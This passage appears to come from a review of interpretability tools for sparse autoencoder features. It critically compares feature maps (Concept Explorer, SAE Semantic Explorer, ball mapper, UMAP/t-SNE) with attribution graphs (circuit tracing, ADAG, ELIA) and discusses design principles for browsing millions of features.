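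Each remaining point also joins the "region of influence" of one landmark, usually one of its neighbors. When the user selects a landmark, HUMAP draws the points in its region. The landmarks already on the screen barely move, so the user can see how the new picture relates to the old one. If the user ran UMAP again on the selected points, the clusters could be arranged completely differently.

Marcílio-Jr and colleagues tested HUMAP on four datasets of up to 70,000 points. On two of them, it kept fewer of each point's near neighbors together than HSNE, an older hierarchical method, although the gap was large only on a dataset of cells. On images of handwritten digits, HUMAP did better than HSNE at the top levels. The researchers explain that HUMAP gives up some local detail to preserve relationships between distant groups. This is a drawback for a feature browser, because a person who has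 found an interesting feature usually wants to see its closest neighbors next.

### From one landmark to 20 features

Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried Concept Explorer on 36,864 features from one feed-forward layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model, kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most, and had GPT-5 mini write a short explanation of the feature from those passages. They then used an embedding model to turn each explanation into a vector. They gave HUMAP only these vectors, so Concept Explorer places features by their descriptions. The map that Li and colleagues built for ConceptViz does the same.

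The main view draws landmarks as circles, with larger circles for larger regions of influence. Clicking a landmark shows its explanation and top-activating passages, and users can add their own labels to parts of the map. In one example, a landmark just above the lowest level has 20 features in its region. Opening the region shows features for programming tokens and decorative symbols on the left, placeholder markers and the Java annotation "@Override" at the upper right, and list separators at the lower right. A person can read 20 explanations in a few minutes, but if every region were this small, the level would have more than 1,800 landmarks, so users also need the levels above it.

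The placeholder markers are probably a labeling mistake. The prompt for GPT-5 mini put double angle brackets around each token that activated the feature, and 16 of the 21 explanations listed under "Markers" in the appendix mention double angle brackets. One describes brackets "used to obfuscate periods" in web addresses and cites an address with brackets around the period before "com". The original address almost certainly had an ordinary period that the prompt highlighted. The feature may well respond to periods in web addresses, but the map puts it beside other features that GPT-5 mini misdescribed in the same way.

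Marcílio-Jr and Eler present these markers as concepts that Concept Explorer discovered, but they are more useful as evidence of a flaw in the explanations. Someone who opened one of these features alone might accept its description, while 16 similar descriptions in one place look suspicious. A map of explanations is therefore a good way to find errors that affect many explanations at once, even though it can't show which features are related inside the model.

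The punctuation cluster has a different problem, because five of its 17 listed explanations describe little more than a response to a period at the end of a sentence. The features might be near-copies of one another or respond to periods in different contexts that GPT-5 mini's explanations omit. Another explanation in the cluster does specify a context, periods before phrases such as "This is because". Comparing the features' directions, or checking whether they are active on the same periods, would help determine whether they are near-copies.

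Concept Explorer is also meant to reveal rare concepts. It suggests looking for points far from any dense group, landmarks with small regions, and explanations unlike the others. These signs measure how unusual an explanation is, not how often the feature is active. The rare feature in the punctuation example, for instance, responds to dashes and list markers, which are common in ordinary text. An isolated feature could also be hard to find from the top level, because few random walks would end at it and it would probably not become a landmark. The user would have to open the region that contains it.

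Marcílio-Jr and Eler report only this use case and no user study. They chose which clusters to open and named the categories themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would find the same groups or interpret them correctly.

### Starting from a list of concepts

SAE Semantic Explorer begins with a list of words sorted into categories. Yan and colleagues mainly used THINGSplus, a human-curated set of 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, such as "panda" under mammals. They also used a language model to write a list of 1,683 academic topics from eight disciplines. For each concept, the system searches Neuronpedia for Gemma 2 2B features whose explanations are similar to the concept. The search covers about 65,000 features in each of the model's 26 layers and by default keeps those with a similarity above 0.5.

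A bar chart shows how many concepts have matching features in each layer. After choosing a layer, the user can pin a category such as food and see which other categories share features with it. Two linked maps then show the features, one made with UMAP and the other with ball mapper.

Unlike Concept Explorer, this system positions features by their own vectors. Explanations determine which features appear, but features that are close together in the original space are similar in the model, not only in how their explanations are worded. Yan and colleagues don't specify whether they used the encoder weights or the decoder directions, and two features could be close by one measure and far apart by the other.

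This difference matters when an explanation is incomplete. In several layers, a search for "fox" returns features about Fox News, and the nearest neighbor is a feature related to wolves. If the map were based on explanations, the "Fox News" feature would probably appear near features about other media companies. Its closeness to the wolf feature suggests that it may also respond to the animal, or to the word "fox" in general. Typing "The fox ran into the woods" would test this.

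But the wolf could also be the nearest feature to Fox News only because of which concepts were on the list. The maps contain only the features that matched a concept, so a list of animals and household objects could leave out features for other news channels, one of which might be much closer than the wolf.

### Ball mapper on seven points

Ball mapper draws a graph instead of trying to give every feature an accurate position. Dłotko (2019) describes a greedy version in *Ball mapper*. The user chooses a radius, and the algorithm draws a ball of that radius around the first point that no ball covers yet. It repeats this until every point is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and a link joins two nodes if their balls share a point.

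Suppose seven points lie on a line, with A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and E, F and G at 7, 8 and 9. With a radius of 1.5, the algorithm draws four balls:

| Center of the ball | Points inside it |
|---|---|
| A | A, B |
| C | B, C, D |
| E | E, F |
| G | F, G |

The balls around A and C share B, so they are linked. The balls around E and G share F, so they are linked too. The graph has two separate pieces, one for each group of points. The procedure uses only distances, so it works the same way with thousands of dimensions.

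The radius strongly affects the graph. With a radius of 0.5, the graph consists of seven unconnected nodes. With a radius of 4.5, the ball around A contains A to D, the ball around E contains D to G, and D joins the two groups because it is in both. SAE Semantic Explorer estimates a starting radius from the distances between all pairs of features. It then shrinks the radius by 10% at a time until no node has more than five features, a limit that users can change.

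This limit keeps the nodes readable but can remove links. If the limit in the example were two, the ball around C would have to shrink until it contained only C, and it would lose its link to the ball around A even though no points had moved. A gap in the graph may therefore come from the size limit rather than a real separation between groups of features.

The main example of what ball mapper adds is a node with three features about music albums. Two of them are nearest neighbors in the original space, but UMAP did not keep them close together, so someone who selected a small area of the UMAP picture could have found one and missed the other. Users can place each node at the average UMAP position of its features, which makes such disagreements easier to see, or switch to a clearer layout based on the links.

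Yan and colleagues also found a node with features for sugar, honey and bees, which connects the food features to the animal features. They found a path of overlapping balls from computer science to mathematics too, which they take to illustrate how the model encodes relationships between fields. But a series of short steps can connect points that are far apart, as the links between the balls around A and C connect A to D in the earlier example. In a crowded collection, such paths might connect many unrelated features. The path would be more convincing if it were shorter than typical paths between unrelated subjects.

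### What UMAP and t-SNE distort

Some distortion is unavoidable in a flat picture. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,001 points can all be the same distance apart, but on a plane only three can. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2026) cites a proof that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions will misrepresent neighborhoods for almost all inputs.

Their own proofs are about t-SNE, a method older than UMAP that also tries to keep near neighbors together. It computes how strongly point *i* is associated with point *j* as

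$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

Adding the same number to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the result doesn't change. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 96 makes them 97 and 100, which correspond to distances of about 9.85 and 10. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture, with a clear gap between them.

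The formula for link strength in UMAP and HUMAP has a similar property, because it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbor. In the earlier example, the point's neighbors were at distances of 1, 2 and 3, but its link strengths would be the same if they were at 101, 102 and 103. An isolated feature therefore has a full-strength link to its nearest neighbor, however far away that neighbor is. This is another reason to doubt that users can recognize rare concepts by their position in Concept Explorer.

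Researchers disagree somewhat about how well t-SNE shows outliers. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, consider both methods suitable for finding them, partly because people did this well in an earlier user study. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments it often drew distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. Users may well be able to spot the outliers that remain visible, but they can't assume that a point inside a cluster belongs there.

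Jeon and colleagues also consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding clusters and a point's near neighbors. They recommend methods such as PCA for judging how far apart points or clusters are, how well categories separate, and how dense a cluster is. In the 136 visual analytics papers they reviewed, t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31, and researchers often used both for these judgments despite their unsuitability. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the 12 practitioners interviewed used UMAP partly because they feared reviewers would criticize a less familiar alternative.

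One finding from SAE Semantic Explorer depends on such a comparison. On the UMAP maps, the THINGSplus features form a dense group in early layers, separate into two main clusters in the middle layers, and merge again in late layers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model first learns broad representations, then specialized ones, and finally combines them. But UMAP represents distances between clusters poorly, and the ball mapper graph shows many smaller clusters in the middle layers instead of two.

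Their claim about food and electronic devices has better support. Features for these categories are mixed together in layer 0 and more clearly separated in layer 25, in both the UMAP picture and the ball mapper graph. One could check this without a map by comparing, at each layer, the average cosine similarity between features in the same category with the average between features in different categories.

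### Split, absorbed and unstable features

Even a map without distortion would show any defects in the features themselves. A polysemantic feature, for example, has no single correct place on the map. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that one feature in a 4,096-feature autoencoder responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film characters. A 131,072-feature autoencoder had separate features for these meanings.

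Larger autoencoders can also cause feature splitting, where a broad feature that seemed fine in a smaller autoencoder is replaced by several narrow ones. In a related problem called absorption, a broad feature stays inactive on some examples that fit its description because a narrow feature activates instead.

Peng and colleagues' data on the first letters of words illustrate both problems. In an autoencoder with 512 features, one feature was a reasonable detector for an initial "a". It was active on nearly all the test examples that started with "ab", "ah" or "as", and on 88% of those that started with "ap". In an autoencoder with 2,048 features, the closest equivalent was still active on every "ah" example but on 24% of the "ab" examples. A separate feature was active on 87% of the "ab" examples, and its direction included part of the general "a" direction. An explanation such as "words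 that start with *a*" would seem to fit both versions of the broad feature, so a map of explanations would put them in the same place.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that autoencoders trained on the same activations, but with different random starting values, can learn substantially different features. Even a feature with a clear explanation may not reappear when training is repeated. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in its experiments, about 64% of features were stable across training runs when the sparsity setting *k*, which limits how many features can be active at once, was 64. The share was about 56% with a *k* of 128 and close to zero with 256.

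However, features may be less arbitrary than these results suggest. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders of nine sizes on vectors from two embedding models. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger one. Some broad features, including the one for "a", disappeared as the autoencoder grew but returned at the largest sizes. When the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features as the largest ones, these features no longer disappeared. The researchers conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

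The two sets of results are difficult to combine because the studies measured different things, and embedding models may behave differently from models that generate text. Allowing more active features preserved broad features in one study but coincided with less stability between training runs in the other. A map of one autoencoder therefore shows one possible way of dividing up a model's activations, and anyone who draws conclusions from its clusters should check whether those clusters reappear in another autoencoder.

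Yan and colleagues see problems like these as a reason to concentrate on chosen concepts. But their search keeps features whose explanations resemble a word on the list, and an unstable or polysemantic feature can have such an explanation as easily as a good one, so the search doesn't remove the bad features. The "transform" feature might match a search for any of its meanings. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the explanations.

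Filtering by stability would address the problem more directly. Six statistics from a single training run predicted, with an AUC of 0.869, which features would reappear in other runs, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. Users could therefore hide the features least likely to reappear, without having to train several autoencoders. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also builds autoencoders from features that recurred across runs, and reports that stability can increase without making the reconstructions worse. Google DeepMind acknowledges that many of Gemma Scope's more than 30 million features probably overlap, and a similar filter could remove near-duplicates.

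### What a list of concepts leaves out

Curation is easier to justify when a researcher has a specific question, such as whether a model represents animals and food separately. A list of animals and foods suits that question, and thousands of features for program code would get in the way. The same list is a poor way to find out what the model represents in general. THINGSplus covers concrete objects, so a map based on it would leave out most of the programming features that stood out on PAIR's map.

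*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have named in advance. If the concept is known, labeled examples or a simple prompt often work better. The paper's examples of learned features include criticism of inaction by Congress, people named Katie or Kathryn, and words that end in "it". Hardly anyone would think to list all three. SAE Semantic Explorer gives up part of this advantage because users must name concepts first, although a neighboring feature can still surprise them, as the wolf did.

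Users could estimate how much a list leaves out by counting the features in a layer that match none of its concepts, then reading the passages that activate a random sample of those features. The list would be missing little if the sample were mostly noise or duplicates, but if many clear concepts turned up, users could add them to the list and search again.

A complete map includes the unexpected features, but users still have to notice them among thousands of others. Concept Explorer's published use case is weak evidence that they will, because one would expect to find features for punctuation and programming symbols in almost any language model, and the strangest group on the map probably came from the labeling prompt.

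## Attribution graphs: showing only the features behind one output

An attribution graph starts from one answer, such as the word "Austin" at the end of one prompt, and shows the features that influenced it and how they influenced each other. A map of a feature collection, by contrast, includes thousands of features that play no part in that answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and an average of 235 were active on each token. At that rate, a ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 active features, most of which matter little to the answer.

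### Tracing a prediction through heads and neurons

An earlier system, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), uses the model's own components. It draws the calculation for one prompt as a grid, with a column for each token and circles for the residual stream after each attention and feed-forward block. The tool works backward from a chosen prediction and keeps only the connections that contribute more than a user-adjustable threshold.

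Clicking an attention line shows which heads were responsible for it. Beside each head's attention weights, the tool plots the head's contributions, which add up to its importance at that step. A head with large weights but little influence therefore looks faint in the contribution plot, though it would stand out in an ordinary heatmap. Clicking a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most, and the logit lens shows which tokens each neuron promotes or suppresses.

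In one example, a small model completes the end date of a war that began in 1732. The graph highlights a feed-forward block in layer 10 that promotes numbers greater than 32. The method is about 100 times faster than patching because it doesn't need a separate run for every component. But Tufanov and colleagues report no user study, and many of the neurons the tool lists will be polysemantic.

### Transcoders

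Anthropic's graphs replace the neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder can show what a layer contains but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder can replace a feed-forward layer because it takes the layer's input and predicts its output. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few active features at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer *ℓ* is

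$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where **a** holds the feature activations at each layer and the matrices *W* convert them into outputs.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits part of the mechanism.

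Replacing all the feed-forward layers with transcoder features changes the model's behavior. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each layer's output that the features miss, as an "error", and reuse the original attention weights. The output then matches the original model's exactly, although the replacement may compute it differently.

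### Nodes, edges and pruning

Each node in the graph is an active feature at one token, an input token, an error, or a possible next token. An edge from *s* to *t* measures the direct effect of one node on another:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a* is the source's activation and *w* is the connection's strength on this prompt. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 1 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 4 × 1 = 4. If a "state" feature adds 1.5 and an error subtracts 0.5, the total input to "Texas" is 4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5. The "Texas" feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

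Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales the inputs to each node so they add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, it multiplies the edge weights along each path between them and adds up the results. If "Austin" gets 20% of its input directly from "Texas" and 50% from a "say Austin" feature, which itself gets 60% of its input from "Texas", the influence of "Texas" is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The software keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen share of the total influence.

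The threshold greatly affects what the user sees. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score estimates how much of the important nodes' input the graph still explains.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

### Dallas, Texas and Austin on the screen

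Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, which Neuronpedia offers in the browser. In their main example, Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The question is whether the model first identifies "Texas" or goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The main pane gives each token a column and each layer a row, with the prompt at the bottom and the possible next tokens at the top. A user can start from "Austin" and work backward. Clicking a node lists the nodes that affect it most and the nodes it affects most. Another pane shows the selected feature's top-activating examples and the tokens it promotes, as on an ordinary feature page, and lets the user label the feature.

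The user pins nodes that seem important, and the pinned nodes appear in a separate, smaller graph. The user can combine pinned nodes with similar roles into a "supernode". The graph that Hanna and colleagues shared has 26 pinned nodes: the output, three input words and 22 features. They grouped 19 of the features into five supernodes. The "Texas" supernode contains six features from layers between 4 and 20, all at the token "Dallas". Another supernode, at the next token, "is", contains features that represent capital cities or promote the name of one.

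A supernode groups features by what matters in one prompt, so they may differ in other ways. For the Claude 3.5 Haiku version of this example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas feature that responds to the state's law and government. Its legal meaning is irrelevant here but could matter in a question about a court.

### Testing the Texas step

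The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check what it shows against the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features became less active, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

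They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku output "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma by multiplying the Texas activations by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their usual values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

These results are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. Haiku's graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

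The change in the answer is stronger evidence than the changes in other features because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, their procedure guarantees that some features will respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so these tests are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

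### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate depends on what they found satisfying, so other users might get a different figure. The published examples come from the successful cases, and even there the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does.

Much of the work on an attribution graph is labeling its features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that a full graph takes one to two researcher-hours. A newcomer may need far longer. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes several days of annotating the Dallas graph by hand.

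People also misinterpret features. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, but from its top-activating examples they first thought it represented any sum ending in 5. They found such errors by plotting the features' activations on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For most subjects, researchers don't have a complete list of possible inputs to check.

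Error nodes have no inputs, so a user can't trace a path back through them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognized the request. Graphs also leave out features that other features have switched off, although their inactivity may explain the answer.

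Each graph describes only one prompt. In a review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to execution traces, which record one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Graphs are also hard to compare because features can be very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

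### Adding attention to the graph

The original graphs include the information moved by attention heads, but they don't show why the heads attend where they do. For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed little more than that Haiku answered "B" because the prompt contained a "B". To address this problem, Kamath and colleagues introduced QK attribution, which can identify the features behind a head's attention pattern.

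In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features. The research group OpenMOSS had trained a sparse replacement for the model's attention layers and transcoders for its feed-forward layers. According to Lin and colleagues, the graph shows attention features as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle lists the feature pairs that explain why it attends from one token to another. Users can now investigate attention inside the graph, but they also have a second kind of feature to label.

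### Grouping features automatically

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar directions or connections, but none of their methods could produce all the groups they needed. Patel and colleagues instead use a language model, GPT-5 mini, which first writes a description of each feature in a pruned Gemma graph. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or removes groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

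Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model described each group, and a model then used that description to pick out the group's member from ten features. With groups of similar size, it succeeded 81% to 83% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. When the model had to pick out passages that activate the group's features, it scored about 82% for both.

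The higher score doesn't mean that the automatic groups explain the model better. GPT-5 mini groups features by their descriptions, and groups whose descriptions fit together score higher on the test. People also consider a feature's role in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues included in their "Michael Jordan" group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because its response to Jordan was what mattered. That choice would probably lower the group's score. The test also replaced the labels people had written with generated ones, so it compared only the groupings.

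For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. This is better evidence, though the task is easy because the annotating model receives the prompt and can probably link Dallas to Texas. On arithmetic, where the important differences are less obvious, the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

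### Grouping by cause and effect

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group components by what they do in the graph. They use ordinary neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, although the method also works with learned features. For each neuron, they calculate how much every input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. They then compare two neurons by the cosine similarity of their inputs, *a*, and of their outputs, *c*, setting negative values to zero:

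$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

If two neurons respond to nearly the same words (*a* = 0.9) but have different effects (*c* = 0.1), their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. ADAG averages this score over many prompts and divides the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose.

ADAG has language models write several descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, scores them by simulation, and keeps the best. On eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas prompt, the generated descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average and a human expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the generated descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. However, the generated descriptions had an advantage because they were chosen as the best of 20 attempts using the same scoring method.

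Without human grouping, ADAG produced a "Dallas Texas" group of neurons. Switching off these neurons reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes makes Llama tell a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. The model normally gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses. This rose to 88% when they switched off a group labeled "pills safety redirect", and to 90% when they doubled the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt.

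### Generated explanations in ELIA

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application for people who can't interpret such graphs themselves. The application analyzes OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One page shows a graph of transcoder features, and the others cover the influence of input words and the kind of task the model is performing. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that accepts images, uses a picture of the graph and a summary of its data to write an explanation in ordinary language. Users can also open a small part of the graph or a single feature.

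Eighteen computer science undergraduates, mostly with little or moderate experience with language models, tried all three pages in about an hour. They rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Novices got 95% of the answers right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23).

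Eidt and Feldhus suggest that ELIA's explanations reduced the gap between novices and experts, but the study can't show this because nobody used ELIA without them. The questions may also have been easy for both groups. With 18 participants and nearly perfect scores, the study could also have missed a real effect of experience. The interviews are more useful for designers. Participants found the main graph overwhelming but praised the view of a small part of it, and they often relied on the person running the session for context.

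### Who checks the labels

In ELIA, Qwen does much of the checking of its own explanations. It labels the features, writes the explanation and extracts the factual claims. A program checks numbers and names against the data, and Qwen checks the more general claims. ELIA marked 297 of 308 claims about the graphs (96%) as verified.

That figure is little evidence that the feature labels are right. ELIA confirmed that a feature in layer 10 concerns countries by relying on the feature's label, which Qwen had written. It accepted a claim that early layers encode the basic elements of the text partly because this is a well-known general principle, and the same claim would pass for almost any prompt. The transcoder also has only 512 features per layer, so a label such as "country-related phrases" may cover a mixture of things.

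Removing the features and paths that ELIA identified changed the output more than removing random ones did, which suggests that they matter but doesn't test whether their labels are accurate. ADAG's pill experiment shows why labels need a separate test. Switching off a group labeled "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 0%, although the label suggests the rate should rise. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised the rate to 56%, also the opposite of what the label suggests. The paper gives another group two different labels, "urgent medication reminders" and "medical pronouns", while Arora and colleagues think it mainly helps the model follow instructions.

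Neuronpedia lets users steer supernodes directly from a graph, so they can test a label by predicting what steering will do and checking the result. This is practical for a few graphs, but not for the thousands that automatic annotation can label. Patel and colleagues labeled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had GPT-5.4 choose ten for people to read. Two were interesting, including one where features for rivers were active before the model completed "the North" with "Fork", the start of a river's name. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so a wrong label could have hidden an interesting graph.

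## Design principles for browsing millions of features

Even at 30 seconds each, viewing all 50 million features and other vectors on Neuronpedia would take one person 208 working years of 2,000 hours. A 1920 by 1080 display has about 2.07 million pixels, so showing them all at once would put about 24 on each pixel. Volunteers can't explain enough of them to help much. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that visitors wrote more than 10,000 explanations when part of the site was a game, and that half of these scored higher than GPT-4's, but 10,000 is only 0.02% of 50 million.

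Visualization researchers studied collections too large to read long before sparse autoencoders existed. Most of their principles come from work on maps, documents and networks, where a person can open an item and see what it is. Each principle needs some adjustment for features, because a feature's description may be wrong and there are several ways to measure how similar two features are.

### Overview first

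The best-known principle comes from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The user sees the whole collection, enlarges an interesting part, removes what is irrelevant, and opens individual items last. Shneiderman also wanted systems to show how items relate, keep a history of the user's actions, and let the user save a selection.

According to the paper, an overview beside a detail view can support a zoom factor of 3 to 30, designers can add intermediate views to go further, and opening individual items becomes practical once a few dozen remain. If each view contains a thirtieth of the features in the previous one, four steps reduce 50 million features to about 62. If each view contains a third, 13 steps reduce them to about 31.

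Users also have to choose the right region at every step. If they choose correctly 90% of the time, they reach the right group 66% of the time after four steps, but only 25% after 13. A deep hierarchy of features therefore needs very good labels. In Concept Explorer and ConceptViz, the labels come from automated explanations, so a mistake in the explanations can lead users to the wrong region near the top of the hierarchy.

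Shneiderman also noted that someone who knows the name New Orleans but not where the city is may find it faster in an alphabetical list than on a map. Similarly, a researcher who has a feature's number from a paper needs a search box.

### Counts and filters

An overview can show counts of items instead of drawing each one. Liu and Heer's *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* describes imMens, a system that sorts records into bins and draws one mark per bin, so the number of marks depends on the number of bins rather than the number of records. Because imMens computes many of the counts in advance, it can update 25 linked charts of a billion records 50 times a second.

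A grid could arrange features by activation density on one axis and explanation score on the other, with 100 steps on each. Its 10,000 cells would contain an average of 5,000 features each. A researcher could see how many features are active on more than 1% of tokens, and whether their explanations tend to score badly. The grid would not require a measure of similarity between features. But a cell with three features would look empty beside one with 300,000, so users could miss rare kinds of feature. Liu and Heer dealt with a similar problem by letting users switch bar charts to a logarithmic scale and adjust the range of colors in a grid.

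Faceted filtering lets users combine choices on several independent attributes, or facets, and see how many items remain. Suitable facets include a feature's model, layer, activation density and predicted stability across training runs, all of which are known or measurable without an explanation of the feature. The feature table in SAEfarer, which Kerrigan and colleagues designed to help users pick features worth opening, works similarly with error rates and activation rates.

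Topic is a harder facet because it usually depends on the explanations. People tend to find fixed categories easier to understand than automatic clusters, whose contents and names are less predictable. In SAE Semantic Explorer (Yan et al.), selecting a fixed category highlights its features in both maps. But a fixed list leaves out topics its makers didn't think of.

### Maps of millions of texts

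Two general-purpose tools show how a map can work at this scale. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) starts with a 2D position for every text or image, usually from UMAP. It divides the plane into four equal squares, divides each of those into four, and so on, to form a quadtree. It treats all the texts in a square as one long document and labels the square with words that are common there but rare elsewhere. It then merges the squares, four at a time, to label larger areas.

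When a user zooms in, WizMap replaces the labels for larger squares with labels for smaller ones. Contour lines show where the items are densest, and a search box highlights every item that contains a given word. On a laptop, WizMap summarized 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail in about 55 seconds. The largest example displays 3.6 million points, half of them prompts for an image generator and half the resulting images.

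Ten rounds of division would produce 1,048,576 squares. If 50 million features were spread evenly, each square would contain about 48, close to the few dozen at which Shneiderman thought people could start opening items. Real features would be far from evenly spread. The squares also don't follow the shapes of clusters. If a group of superhero features lay where four squares meet, each square would contain only part of it, and the labels might describe other features instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries are sensitive to the size of the squares.

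*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by labeling dense groups of points. The tool, from Apple, also charts each additional column of data, and a selection in any chart filters the map and the other charts. In a collection of 196,630 wine reviews, choosing the United States, France and Italy leaves 140,732. An analyst can then plot price against score, select the cheap wines with high scores, and save the selection to a file. A researcher could do the same with features, using layer and activation density as the columns.

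Embedding Atlas can draw 4 million points at 60 frames per second on a laptop, and more than 10 million at 25. But the test window had 2.56 million pixels, so even 4 million points amount to 1.6 per pixel. A computer can therefore smoothly draw far more points than a person can tell apart. For larger collections, Embedding Atlas can show density with shading and contours, which is another form of aggregation.

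Neither paper reports a user study. The people in the usage examples are imaginary, and two of Embedding Atlas's own researchers made the comparison with rival tools. There is good evidence that these tools can handle millions of points, but none that they help users understand a collection better.

### What changes when the dots are features

The drawing methods, linked filters, multilevel labels and saved selections should all work with features, but cluster labels are harder to check. Anyone who doubts a label on a map of wine reviews can read a few of the reviews. A feature map made from explanations shows only a language model's descriptions of the features, so checking a label requires opening the features themselves.

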